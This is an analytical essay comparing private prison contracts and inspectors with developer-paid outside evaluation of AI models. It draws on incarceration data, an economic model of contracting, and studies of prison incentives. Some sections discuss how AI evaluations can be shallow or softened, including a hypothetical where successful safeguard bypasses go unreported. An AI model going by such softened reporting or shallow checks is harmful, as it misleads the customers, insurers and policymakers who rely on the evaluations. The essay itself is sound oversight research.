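# Private prisons and paid AI evaluators: what contracting out state functions shows about commercial oversight of AI safety

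## What are contracted prisons, what is outside AI evaluation, and why compare them?

A contracted prison, more often called a private prison, is one that a government pays a company to run. The government keeps the legal power to imprison people, while the company supplies the guards, the meals and sometimes the building. Governments in the United States, Australia and Britain began contracting out prisons in the 1980s and 1990s, and they have contracted out immigration detention, electronic tagging and probation supervision on similar terms.

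Outside evaluation of AI is much newer. A company that trains and releases AI models (a developer) gives a separate organisation (an evaluator) access to a model or to records of the developer's safety work, and the evaluator reports what it finds. The developer often chooses the evaluator and may also pay it.

Contracted prisons and outside AI evaluation involve very different work, but they share a problem of oversight. In both cases, a private company does something the public depends on, and few outsiders can see how well it does it. Much therefore depends on who inspects the company and who pays the inspectors. It is misleading to equate the evaluator with the prison company, even though both are contractors, and one real contract helps show why.

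### One contract and its four roles

Tennessee's Department of Correction pays CoreCivic, one of the two largest American prison companies, to run several of the state's prisons, including Trousdale Turner Correctional Center. The department is the *purchaser* and CoreCivic is the *operator*. In most such contracts the price is a per diem, a fixed sum per prisoner per day. Pfaff's *The Incentives of Private Prisons* cites Arizona's contract with the GEO Group, CoreCivic's main rival, for the Phoenix West prison. The 2005 contract set the price at $61.50 per inmate per day, since raised to $69.57. The price clause takes up eleven words of an agreement nearly 150 pages long.

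The third role is the *inspector*, which is any person or body that checks the operator against a standard, whoever pays for the check. In Tennessee, the department does much of the inspecting itself. The contract sets staffing levels, and department officials charge the company damages when it falls short. Prison Legal News reports that they charged $10.8 million between July 2020 and June 2022.

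Someone also has to check the inspector, and in Tennessee state auditors do this. They found 30% of guard posts vacant in the department and 42% in CoreCivic's prisons. Annual turnover among guards averaged 37% at the department and 146% at CoreCivic, so the average CoreCivic post changed hands more than once a year. At Trousdale Turner turnover was 188%, although the contract allowed only 50%. The audit reflects on the department as much as on the company, because the department was responsible for enforcing that limit. The US Department of Justice also opened a civil rights investigation of Trousdale Turner, but two years later its status is unclear, according to Akers's *The DOJ Investigation Into Trousdale Turner Remains in Limbo*.

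Many contracts bring in a second, private inspector. The American Correctional Association (ACA) is a professional body that accredits prisons that apply and pay its fee. A prison contract from the Texas Department of Criminal Justice has a clause on ACA accreditation and separate clauses on the state's own inspections, its monitoring criteria and audits by other agencies. When the Mississippi Department of Corrections sought a company to run its Wilkinson County prison, it listed ACA accreditation first among the required services. So a prison can have one inspector who works for the purchaser and another who is paid by the operator. The second arrangement is *client-paid inspection*, in which the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector.

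### Private prisons since the 1980s

Pfaff traces the idea of private prisons to convict leasing in the American South after the Civil War, but dates the modern industry to 1983. That year, three men founded Corrections Corporation of America, now CoreCivic, and opened a detention centre for immigrants in a former Houston hotel. According to Brookings, the US incarceration rate more than tripled in the two decades after 1980, and state officials with overcrowded prisons turned to companies to build or run new ones. By the early 2010s, private prisons held between 130,000 and 140,000 people, about 8% of American prisoners.

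That number has since fallen by about a third. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025), the federal government's statistical count, puts it at 88,600 at the end of 2023, or 7.1% of all prisoners. Those prisoners were concentrated in certain states. Montana placed 48.7% of its prisoners with private operators, and New Mexico, Arizona and Tennessee each placed more than a quarter, while USAFacts' *How many states use private prisons?* (2026) counts only 28 states that used them. The 88,600 included about 13,400 federal prisoners in halfway houses or on home confinement; the federal Bureau of Prisons had stopped using secure private prisons in November 2022, under an order that President Trump later reversed.

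Australia's first private prison, Borallon in Queensland, opened in January 1990. An official review had earlier called the state's prison system "tired, demoralised [and] inefficient", as quoted in Civil Liberties Australia's *Why does Australia have so many private prisons*. Eight private prisons now hold an average of 7,534 people a day, or 16.5% of Australian prisoners, according to the Productivity Commission's *Report on Government Services 2026* (2026). The share was 19% a decade earlier.

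England and Wales had nine privately managed prisons in March 2001, according to a minister's list in Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament. A tenth was about to open, and one of the nine was about to return to public management, which shows that a purchaser can take a prison back. The private share is now larger than in either of the other countries. Public prisons hold about three-quarters of prisoners, according to *Cost of a prison place rises above £60,000 per year* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Prisons data* gives a total of 85,858 prisoners in June 2026, so private prisons hold roughly 21,000. The government is committed to "a mixed market in custodial services", according to a minister's answer in the Ministry of Justice's *Prisons* (2026).

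In ordinary imprisonment, then, private operators are a minority everywhere, and their share is shrinking in the United States and Australia. Immigration detention, by contrast, has grown. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people to make sure they attend hearings and comply with removal orders, not to punish them. It used 134 facilities in January 2025 and 272 in July 2026, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *ICE's Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste*, after Congress gave the agency an extra $45 billion. *ICE Detention Charts, Updated* (Sawyer, 2026) shows that the number of people in detention rose from about 39,000 to a peak of 71,078 in mid-January 2026, and was 65,861 on August 5. This growth accounts for almost all of the past year's rise in the number of people behind bars in the country, according to Prison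 Policy Initiative's *New Mass Incarceration* (2026).

Estimates of the private share of immigration detention vary. The Migration Policy Institute put 86% of detainees in privately run facilities in early 2025. For January 2026, Sawyer and Wagner (2026) put 61% under contract with private prisons and another 22% in local jails. Some of the gap may be real, since ICE added sites quickly in the months between. Some may come from classification, because a county can hold the contract with ICE while a company runs the building, and researchers could classify such a facility either way. On either figure, companies hold most of the detainees, and their revenue reflects this. GEO Group's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives revenue of $761 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from $682 million a year before. This reliance on companies may not last in its present form. Romo (2026) reports that CoreCivic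 recently sold four facilities to the Department of Homeland Security for net proceeds of $1.6 billion, and the Brennan Center describes a federal effort to build up the government's own capacity and rely less on contractors.

### What an outside AI evaluation produces

An evaluator can produce three kinds of document. A *test result* shows how often a model succeeds at set tasks, such as writing working attack code, or how often its safeguards stop it from helping a user who asks for such code. In a *risk review*, the evaluator reads the developer's own case that a model is safe enough to release, along with some of the internal evidence behind it, and judges whether the conclusion follows. A *compliance audit* compares what the developer does with what it has promised or what a law requires, such as rules on who may copy the model's files or who must approve a release.

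Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for an audit that covers all three. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Frontier models are those no more than about a year behind the most capable. Testing a model on its own isn't enough, they argue, because risk also comes from the hardware it runs on and from how the company makes decisions, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

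The developer uses these documents to decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. Business customers, insurers, investors and policymakers then rely on them for their own decisions, since they cannot inspect the model themselves. How far they can rely on a report depends on what the evaluator was able to see. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at level one. At the lower levels, the evaluator takes much of its information from the company on trust. Only at level four could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and that level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Reports also become outdated faster than prison inspections do, because a developer can change a model, or the software around it, within days of the test.

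### Which prison role matches the evaluator

| | Contracted prison | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work that others judge | The operator | The developer |
| Buys that work | The government | Customers who use the model |
| Inspects it | The government's monitors; often a private accreditor | The evaluator |
| Pays the inspector | The government pays its monitors; the operator pays the accreditor | The developer, where the evaluation is client-paid |
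| Checks the inspector | State auditors, in Tennessee | No settled body; Brundage and colleagues propose creating one |

A prison operator sells custody to the government. The government, at least formally, wants the prison to be safe, staffed and decent, and the contract requires this. If the operator leaves posts empty, the government gets less than it paid for, but it is hard for the government to notice this and do something about it.

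A client-paid evaluator sells its report to the company it evaluates. That company may be content with a less thorough evaluation, because a mild report helps it release on schedule and reassure its own customers, while the people whom a missed fault would hurt are not party to the sale. A prison that pays its own accreditor may likewise be content with poor work, whereas poor work by a prison operator cheats the purchaser. The record of prison inspectors therefore bears more closely on AI evaluation than the record of prison companies does. The companies' record still has some use, since thoroughness in an evaluation, like decency in a prison, is hard to write into a contract.

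The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Governments do not always act like customers who want quality. Tennessee's prison department penalised CoreCivic $44.78 million from 2022 to early 2025, then asked legislators to increase the company's contract by $6.8 million (News From The States, *Tennessee levied $44.78 million in penalties against private prison operator*, 2025). Pfaff argues that public prisons have much the same incentives as private ones, because guards' wages, local businesses and legislators' districts all depend on full cells.

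Developers sometimes want a harsh report, because a model that leaks customers' data or helps a criminal is expensive for the company that released it. A sensible developer would want to hear about such a fault first, in private, but may well want the public report to be gentle. Much therefore depends on who controls publication. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

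### Shallow inspection and softened reports

An inspector may not look hard enough to find a fault (a *shallow inspection*), or may find it but omit or understate it in the report (a *softened report*).

Some inspections of American immigration detention are probably shallow. GAO's *Immigration Detention* (2025) compares several sets of inspectors over fiscal years 2022 to 2024. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress. ICE's Office of Detention Oversight passed facilities in 238 of 241 inspections. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman, a separate body within the same department, visited 33 facilities to follow up on a specific complaint or concern and found a breach of the relevant standard at 31 of them.

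The two figures measure different things. The ombudsman's staff investigated specific complaints at places where someone had already reported trouble. ICE's inspectors did record deficiencies, in water quality and kitchen hygiene for example, but passed the facilities anyway, so part of the difference may come from a generous rating scale rather than cursory inspections. Still, 31 out of 33 is a high rate for complaints to prove right if routine inspections were catching most problems. ICE, not the operators, paid these inspectors, but ICE needed the beds, so inspectors can have reasons to be lenient even when the operator isn't paying them. Congress has since removed the ombudsman's office in an April 2026 appropriations act, according to officials cited by GAO, although the post of ombudsman still exists in law.

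Softening is harder to detect, because proving it requires both the original finding and the report that left it out. Suppose an evaluator tries fifty times to get a model to help with a cyberattack and succeeds six times. The developer sees a draft and objects to its tone, and the published version describes the safeguards as having "held in the large majority of attempts". That is true, but readers wouldn't learn that six attempts succeeded. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI assessments rarely has enough detail for an outsider to tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

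Two other failures resemble shallow or soft inspection but are separate from it. In the first, inspectors look carefully and record what they find, but the public does not see the findings. ICE's investigators reviewed 29 deaths in detention and judged the medical care deficient in 23 of them, writing in some reviews that staff had "deviated from safe limits of practice". The *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained these reviews through a freedom of information request, as *This Week by the {Immigration} Numbers (November 9, 2026)* (Kocher, 2026) recounts. In the second, the operator withholds information from the inspector. *Tennessee Lawmakers Demand Answers on Safety in State Youth Prisons* (Pfleger and Swaby, 2026) describes private youth facilities that repeatedly failed to report abuse to the state as the rules required, so even an honest inspector might never have known about it.

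The usual test for whether an inspector under-reports faults is a *back-check*, in which a second, independent party re-measures a sample of the same sites. If the second party finds more faults than the inspector reported, something went wrong the first time. Somebody then has to read the first inspector's notes to find out whether the inspector was careless or deliberately lenient, because the fault counts alone can't show which.

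## Why do contractors cut what a contract cannot specify?

Tennessee's contract with CoreCivic sets staffing levels, and the state can count the guards. A clause requiring guards to be calm, observant and slow to use force would be much less useful, because a court would struggle to decide whether the company had complied. Economists use the term *noncontractible quality* for quality that matters but that nobody can write into a contract precisely enough for a court to enforce.

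A company on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves. If it saves money by breaking a term of the contract, the purchaser can claim damages, but if it saves money by lowering quality that the contract cannot specify, it owes nothing. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem and applies the model to prisons. When Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, the Nobel committee used a manager's choice between two kinds of investment to explain his work (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2016). The model explains why contractors cut quality and shows when contracting out is still the better choice.

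### The model step by step

One manager runs one prison. The manager and the government first agree a fixed price for a basic service. In a private prison this is the contractor's fee, and in a public one it is the manager's wage. The manager then works on two kinds of idea. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. Effort *i* goes into improving quality, which is worth *β(i)* after the expense of the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money, so society's gain over the basic service is:

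c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

Neither kind of idea breaches the contract. The model also assumes that the government can see the effort and the damage clearly but can't prove them to an outsider, so it can't attach a penalty to them.

*The social optimum.* Society does best when the last unit of each effort brings in exactly what it costs. Writing c′ for the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and likewise for the others, the conditions are:

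c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

*The private contractor.* The contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. It gets paid for an improvement only if the government agrees to pay, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore chooses:

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The damage *b* has dropped out. The contractor cuts costs too much, and improves quality less than it should.

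*The public employee.* A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government suffers any loss of quality, so the two sides bargain over the net gain, with the damage already subtracted. But the government can also replace the manager and go on using part of the idea. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that disappears if the manager leaves. The manager can bargain only over that share, and gets half of it:

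(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

Here the manager again takes *b* into account, but receives at most half the benefit of any idea and so does too little of everything. Only an irreplaceable manager (λ = 1) has as much reason to improve quality as the contractor.

In the model, private provision therefore always costs less to run, but its quality may be higher or lower. The government foresees the cuts and can bargain for a lower price at the start, but the contractor still makes them because it has no reason to hold back once the price is fixed.

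### A worked example

If c = 4√e and λ = 0.5, the contractor's condition on the cost side alone is 2/√e = 1. The contractor therefore chooses e = 4 and saves 8, however much damage this does.

Suppose first that the damage is b = 3√e. At e = 4 the damage is 6, so society's gain is 8 − 6 − 4 = −2. Before any adjustment to the price, the contractor is 4 better off and the government is 6 worse off. The public manager's condition is ¼ × 1/(2√e) = 1, which gives e = 1/64. This effort is tiny, but society gains 1/8 − 1/64, or about 0.11.

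Now suppose the damage is only b = √e. The contractor makes the same cuts, the damage is 2, and society gains 8 − 2 − 4 = 2. The public manager chooses e = 9/64, for a gain of about 0.98.

| Gain to society | Damage b = 3√e | Damage b = √e |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Private contractor | −2 | 2 |
| Public employee | 0.11 | 0.98 |

What separates the two cases is how much of each saving comes out of quality: three-quarters in the first and one-quarter in the second. With these numbers the two arrangements break even at three-sevenths, or about 43%. Above one half, the contractor leaves society worse off than if nobody had changed anything. (The square roots depart from the paper in one respect. Hart and colleagues assume that each further cut does at least as much damage as the last. The sums still work because the net saving, c − b, flattens out as effort rises.)

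Leaving out quality improvement understates the case for the contractor. With λ at 0.5, the contractor would collect half the value of any improvement, against a quarter for the public manager. Where improvement matters a great deal, as in weapons design, this difference can make the contractor the better choice, and Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers there. They also favour them for rubbish collection, because careless work does little lasting harm.

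### What the model implies for prisons

A good contract can secure much of what makes a prison decent. CoreCivic's 1990 agreement with the government of Nashville and Davidson County, which Hart and colleagues examined, required ACA accreditation within two years and kept three government employees permanently on the premises. The ACA's food standards specified the number of meals and the calories in them.

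The ACA standard allowed force only as a last resort, for self-defence, for protecting people or property, or for preventing escapes. The Nashville contract, by contrast, allowed non-deadly force to enforce the institution's regulations and orders, which Hart and colleagues call "a weak restriction indeed". The contract followed the ACA in requiring guards to have 120 hours of training in the first year and 40 in each later year. It also required a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience when the prison opened. Beyond that, the company had wide discretion over the quality of its guards, and labour makes up about two-thirds of the cost of running a prison.

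A detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, shows how a company can use that discretion. Esmor won the contract from the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) by significantly underbidding a rival, partly because it assumed lower wages. The contract specified what kinds of worker to hire, but Esmor found it could meet those terms with people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The case is only partly about quality that a contract cannot specify, because Esmor had also broken the contract's written training requirements, and the INS had not done all it could to enforce them.

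The other evidence in the paper is thin. A Tennessee state evaluation recorded 214 injuries at a private prison over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public ones, but the prisons may have reported injuries differently, and the evaluators rated all three highly. Hart and colleagues form "the impression" from such evidence that cost-cutting in prisons does about as much damage as it saves, and that there is limited room for improving quality. In their model, public prisons are the better choice under those conditions. They make this argument most strongly for maximum-security prisons, where guards rely most on the threat of force.

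They conclude only that there is "a plausible theoretical case" against private prisons. They accept that private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, and they cite a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico in which the private one did best. They also allow that judges might send more prisoners to better prisons, which would give contractors a reason to protect quality, though some judges might prefer harsh prisons.

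Politics could bias the decision to privatise in either direction. A corrupt politician can extract a larger bribe by selling a profitable contract than by appointing a warden who has no job security, and so privatises too much. A politician who needs the votes of public employees privatises too little. Hart and colleagues thought corruption was the greater worry in American prisons.

### Replies to the case against contracting

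The model assumes that the government and its contractor are stuck with each other. Volokh (2002), in a legal defence of private prisons that cites the model, objects that a government can watch what a contractor does and hold harmful cuts against it at the next round of bidding, as long as a few rivals exist. The objection is reasonable, but Hart and colleagues point out that a government can also replace a bad public management team, so the threat of switching doesn't obviously favour private firms.

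Switching contractors may also be hard. In *The Panopticon Revisited*, a 1986 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, Gentry warned that the first company to win the contract could become almost impossible to replace, especially if it owned the only suitable building. Colorado's governor had said of a company building a prison there without any commitment from the state, "he thinks that we'll have to contract with him, and he's probably right." Gentry proposed that the state own specialised buildings and put the contract out to bid every two to four years.

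Damage that no court could assess might still cost a contractor money by harming its reputation, contrary to the model's assumption. Logan argued in *Private Prisons* (1988) that investors care about a company's future contracts as well as this year's profit, so the share price of a badly run company should fall even before it loses business. Esmor's shares did fall, from $20 to $7, but only after the riot. Volokh concedes that fear of such a fall may lead companies to hide their problems, but answers that escapes, riots and lawsuits are hard to hide. They are, but poor training is much easier to hide until something goes wrong.

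A purchaser could also try to write more aspects of quality into the contract. Gentry would have paid for results, by fining the company for each death, escape or return to crime. Suppose a prison holds three people, two of whom the company expects to reoffend, and the fine is $100 each. The company adds roughly $200 to its bid. If only one reoffends, it keeps $100, and if all three do, it loses $100. The company therefore has a reason to look for whatever works, and the contract doesn't have to specify the method. Volokh likewise wanted payment tied to a large set of measures, because a company judged on one number will neglect the rest. These proposals challenge the assumption that a contract cannot specify quality, but they work only for what the measures cover. Gentry admitted that a company might brainwash prisoners into good behaviour without incurring a fine.

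Logan thought that government oversight mostly determines whether the profit motive produces good work or corner-cutting, and that a government that wants quality must pay more than the lowest price. Close monitoring could turn what an official sees into evidence that a court would accept, which would weaken the assumption that quality is unverifiable. But Gentry thought a government would often lack a reason to monitor closely. It had contracted out to save money, so it would spend little on monitoring, and the agency that chose the company would share the blame for any scandal. Even Volokh, who thought private prisons were doing acceptably well, expected this to last only as long as governments cared about quality.

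Some Brazilian prisons were run by a company, but a supervisor appointed by the state held control rights. *Private operation with public supervision* (2010) found lower costs in these prisons and similar or better results on a range of quality indicators. A later study of Brazilian outsourcing, *Private Entrepreneurs In Public Services*, also found no evidence of deterioration, and attributed much of this to public supervisors working on site. These results contradict the prediction that private operation lowers quality, but they fit the reasoning behind it, because the contractor needed permission to make cuts from an official who cared about the damage.

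Volokh reported that none of the more rigorous studies available in 2002 had found lower average quality in private prisons. A later, less favourable review, *Outsourcing Public Services*, found mixed results for services with serious contracting problems, with the weight of the evidence on the side of public provision. Outsourcing did rather well for services without such problems, the pattern the model predicts.

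### When the service is an inspection

An inspection contract can specify the number of visits, the length of the checklist and the date of the report, but it cannot easily specify how hard the inspector looks. Suppose a prison inspector reads 20 medical files when 200 would have been sensible, and finds nothing wrong. The report may look the same as one from an inspector who read 200 files in a well-run prison. The contract could require 200 files, but the inspector could then skim them. Similarly, an AI evaluator on a fixed fee can meet a quota of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards with either easy or ingenious attempts.

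In the model's terms, *c* is the labour the inspector saves, *b* is the harm from the faults it misses, and *i* is effort spent on finding better ways to search. The inspector has all the incentives of the private contractor. The problem is probably worse than in a prison, because the purchaser in the model can see the damage, and the buyer of an inspection often can't. Gentry called this "hidden delivery", in which a supplier can provide less than the buyer paid for when the buyer never observes the service. City governments seem to have noticed the difficulty. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising a study of 1,043 American cities, lists inspection, code enforcement and policing among the hardest services to contract out.

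So far this assumes that the buyer wants a deep search. In the model the government bears the loss *b*, which is why giving it control protects quality. In client-paid inspection, most of that loss may fall on other people. Suppose the buyer gives depth a weight *w*, where 1 means that it cares as much as society does. For an inspector whom the buyer employs directly, the condition for cost-cutting becomes:

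(λ/2)[c′(e) − w·b′(e)] = 1

If *w* is 0, the damage drops out here too, and bringing the work in-house no longer protects anyone. The buyer also won't pay for a better search, so nobody has a financial reason to develop one. If *w* is negative, because a clean report is worth more to the buyer than a true one, the buyer may welcome a shallower search even when it saves no money. A government can be such a buyer as well, as ICE was when it needed the beds. (The algebra describes shallow inspection only. Softening a report saves hardly any labour, so it needs a different explanation.)

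Competition then makes testing more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State, where car owners choose who tests their cars. Most facilities also repair cars, so an easy pass can win years of profitable business. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain this. Those facilities were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency rose with each additional competitor, up to about the sixth. Competition increased leniency more at new facilities, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, than at established ones.

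## How were private prisons paid, and what did the payment reward?

In Hart and colleagues' model, the contractor receives a fixed price, so it gains mainly by cutting costs. Many real contracts use other formulas. Some pay for each prisoner held or guarantee payment for a minimum number of beds, some deduct money for specified failures, and a few pay for lower reoffending. Each formula rewards the company for something besides cutting costs, though not always for what the government intended.

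### Payment by the bed

Arizona pays $69.57 a day for each prisoner at Phoenix West, or $25,393 a year. The company earns nothing from an empty bed but still has to pay for the building and most of the guards. If food, clothing and medical care cost $15 a day per prisoner, filling ten empty beds for a year would add about $199,000 to profit.

Private prison companies don't set sentences, but they can influence how long people are held. Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, cites one that bribed two Pennsylvania judges with more than $2.6 million to lengthen sentences and send offenders to its juvenile facility. Companies can also do this legally, because their staff write the disciplinary records that parole boards read.

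An occupancy guarantee protects the company against empty beds. At the Phoenix West price, a company holding 700 people in a 1,000-bed prison would receive $17.8 million a year under a plain per diem and $22.9 million under a 90% guarantee. The difference pays for 200 empty beds. Until the prison passes 900 people, each new arrival adds to the company's costs but not to its revenue. The government has already paid for those beds and can fill them at no extra charge, so below 900 the government, rather than the company, has a financial reason to fill the prison.

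Mississippi promised to pay two private prisons for at least 90% of their beds from May 2001. The promise had no effect because both were usually more than 90% full.

### Longer stays in Mississippi

Mukherjee's study of Mississippi is the most direct test of whether a per diem lengthens imprisonment. Her model weighs the profit from an extra day against the effort of delaying a release. Let P be the per diem, C the company's daily cost and d the number of extra days. The delay earns (P − C)d and costs Md², where M measures how hard delay is to bring about. Profit is highest at:

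d = (P − C) / 2M

For example, with a margin of $18 a day and M at 0.1, the company does best by holding each prisoner 90 days longer. If closer government checks doubled M, the best extension would fall to 45 days.

Men sent to Mississippi's private prisons were younger, had longer sentences and were more often in medium custody than men in its public prisons, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. The way the state assigned prisoners allowed a better comparison. Every new prisoner went first to a public prison for classification. State law required private beds to cost at least 10% less than public ones, and the state filled the private beds first. Private prisons opened, expanded and closed at various dates between 1996 and 2004, and the state filled each new block of beds within two weeks. A man's chance of going to a private prison therefore depended partly on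 whether new private beds happened to open during his sentence.

Mukherjee used these changes in capacity to estimate the effect of private prison on men with sentences of one to six years. Her data cover 26,593 sentences, 19% of which included time in a private prison. She found that going to a private prison added about 90 days to a man's stay (95% confidence interval roughly 38 to 141 days). The average stay across the sample was about two years. An ordinary regression gave an estimate of 85 days, and matching similar prisoners gave 71.

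A board of five state employees, not the companies, made the release decisions by unanimous vote. The board followed the same process for private and public prisons, but it considered each man's conduct. In private prisons, 46% of prisoners had at least one recorded violation, compared with 18% in public prisons. Violations ranged from disobeying a guard to possessing contraband. After Mukherjee allowed for differences between the prisoners, a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points remained.

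The evidence on violations is weaker because the records begin only in 2000, after most of the new beds had opened, so Mukherjee couldn't use the openings to estimate the effect. Private prisons may have punished people too readily, but they may also have had worse conditions that led to more misconduct, or better ways of detecting it. Guards in public prisons may also have ignored violations. The study doesn't establish that any company wrote up prisoners to keep them longer, though the companies collected the per diem for the extra days whatever the reason.

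Longer stays might have been worthwhile if they had reduced crime. Mukherjee counted a man as reoffending if he committed a new felony in Mississippi within three years of release, which about a quarter did. She estimates that private prison raised this rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1. The study therefore doesn't show whether private prisons increased or reduced reoffending.

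The extra days also cost money. Mukherjee assumes that a year costs about $45,000 in a private prison and $50,000 in a public one, so a three-year sentence saves at most $15,000. She estimates that the longer stays used up 48% of that saving and left $7,800. Her estimate of the remaining saving is probably too high, because the 48% appears to come from comparing a 4.8-point increase in the share of the sentence served with the required 10% saving. Her figure of 90 extra days implies a cost of about $11,100, or 74% of the maximum saving. That maximum also assumes three full years in a private prison, but men sent to private prisons spent on average only about 30% of their sentences there, so the state quite possibly saved nothing on them.

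None of this includes the cost to prisoners. Mukherjee cites an estimate that 90 extra days in prison cost about $15,000 in lost wages and greater reliance on welfare, nearly twice the saving she thinks remained.

### For-profit and nonprofit facilities in Florida

Florida's juvenile facilities let researchers separate the effects of private management from those of the pursuit of profit, because companies ran some of them, nonprofits ran a larger number, and the state and county sheriffs ran the rest. *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities* (Bayer and Pozen, 2003) followed 5,322 young people aged 17 or under for a year after their release from moderate- or high-security facilities between 1997 and 1999. Florida tracked reoffending and published the results, but they hardly affected a facility's income unless they were bad enough for it to lose its contract.

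Of the young people who left for-profit facilities, 57.3% had a new adjudication (the juvenile equivalent of a conviction) within a year. The for-profit facilities had taken young people with more serious records, so Bayer and Pozen adjusted for criminal history, age, sex, race, home neighbourhood and the security level the judge had chosen. The table compares the other facilities with the for-profit ones after these adjustments. The last row is the number of days of custody avoided multiplied by $124, the average daily cost.

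| Compared with for-profit facilities | State | Nonprofit | County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer young people with a new adjudication within a year | 5.3 points | 6.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Extra cost per release | $11,563 | $6,123 | $2,760 |
| Fewer days back in custody over about five years | 44 | 58 | 66 |
| Value of those days | $5,456 | $7,192 | $8,184 |

Savings on later custody alone exceeded the nonprofits' extra cost, before counting any benefit to people who would otherwise have been victims of crime. The margin is small enough to be due to chance, but Bayer and Pozen made cautious assumptions, for example that later sentences would be no longer than the first. State facilities cost so much more that whether they are worth the money depends on the value placed on preventing a crime. The county figures come mostly from boot camps, so they may reflect the type of programme rather than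 who ran it.

The adjustments removed only 15% to 25% of the original gap in new adjudications. Officials may still have sent harder cases to the companies for reasons that don't appear in the data, but those unrecorded differences would have to matter much more than the recorded ones to explain the whole gap. The comparison with nonprofits is particularly informative because the companies and the nonprofits were both private contractors working for the same department. A nonprofit has less reason to cut spending on staff or teaching because it can't pay the savings out to owners.

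### Do private prisons save money?

Both studies find that private operators charged less. In Mississippi, much of the saving came from lower wages. Private guards earned about $35,000 a year, compared with about $50,000 for public guards, and had fewer benefits. Whether the taxpayer gained depends on what else the comparison includes.

Private prisons in Florida and Mississippi did not hold easier prisoners than state prisons did, though it was reasonable to suspect this. A company that takes only healthy, well-behaved people will look cheap even if it runs its prisons no better than the state does. In Florida, the companies took more expensive cases, and adjusting for this made their saving look larger. In Mississippi, private prisons held proportionally fewer men in the lowest custody grade and slightly fewer in the best physical health.

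Estimates of savings also depend on how analysts count overheads. Two analyses compared a privately run federal prison at Taft, California, with similar public prisons. One put the saving at about 15% and the other at about 2%, mainly because they adjusted differently for the number of prisoners in each prison and counted different amounts of head-office cost. A government still needs a head office after it signs a contract, and it also needs people to monitor the company. Mississippi's law sensibly counted the cost of monitoring when it required private prisons to cost 10% less.

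The saving also depends on what happens to the public beds. Suppose a state moves 100 people from a public prison that costs $50,000 per prisoner a year to a private one that charges $45,000. Comparing those two figures suggests a saving of $500,000 a year. But if the state keeps the public prison open and fully staffed, it saves only what it would have spent there on those people's food and medicine. If that is $15,000 each, the state saves $1.5 million and pays the private prison $4.5 million, so the move costs it an extra $3 million a year. Mississippi's prisons were overcrowded and the state would otherwise have had to build more, so comparing the full cost per prisoner was fairer there.

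The evidence supports the claim that private prisons charge less per day, but it gives much less support to the claim that they cost less in total once longer stays or more reoffending are included.

### Billing for people whom nobody was monitoring

A daily fee can go wrong in a simpler way if the company also records how many days to charge for. This happened with electronic tagging in England and Wales. An offender under curfew wore a tag, and a box in the home alerted the company if the tag went out of range. G4S and Serco, two large outsourcing companies, held the contracts from 2005. By March 2013 the government had paid £722 million, mainly in monitoring fees.

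*The Ministry of Justice's electronic monitoring contracts* (2013), by Parliament's auditors, the National Audit Office, describes three disputed charging practices. The companies charged for each court order, so Serco charged four fees for monitoring one person under four orders. They charged from the day after their first attempt to fit the equipment, even if they never succeeded. They also kept charging after monitoring had stopped, until a court or prison formally told them to close the order.

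G4S removed one man's tagging equipment on 16 September 2011, two days after the police confirmed that he had gone to prison. The court never sent the closing paperwork, and by 20 May 2013 G4S had charged about £3,000 for 612 days without equipment. Serco billed about £15,500 over almost five years for someone it had never managed to tag. Bail orders usually had no end date, but the companies' computer systems required one, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco entered the year 3000. Channel 4 News' *G4S to pay back £108.9m for overcharging on tagging contract* (2014) reported that some of the people the companies billed for were abroad or dead.

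Nobody discovered this through routine checks. In 2013 the ministry asked the companies for data as it prepared to put the contracts out to bid again. Its staff noticed something odd about the average length of G4S's orders and got no satisfactory explanation. At about the same time, a former worker at G4S's call centre contacted the ministry and the auditors with allegations about the company's practices. The ministry then hired the accountants PwC to investigate, which cost more than £2 million.

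The ministry had no figures of its own to compare with the invoices. The Home Office, which ran the contracts before it, had planned to read the companies' databases directly but dropped the idea in 2006 because of technical problems. As a result, the National Audit Office could not say how many separate people the companies had monitored in any year, and ministers had given Parliament wrong numbers. The National Audit Office (2017) later pointed out that the ministry had also based forecasts for its next tagging programme on 2011 data inflated by the overbilling.

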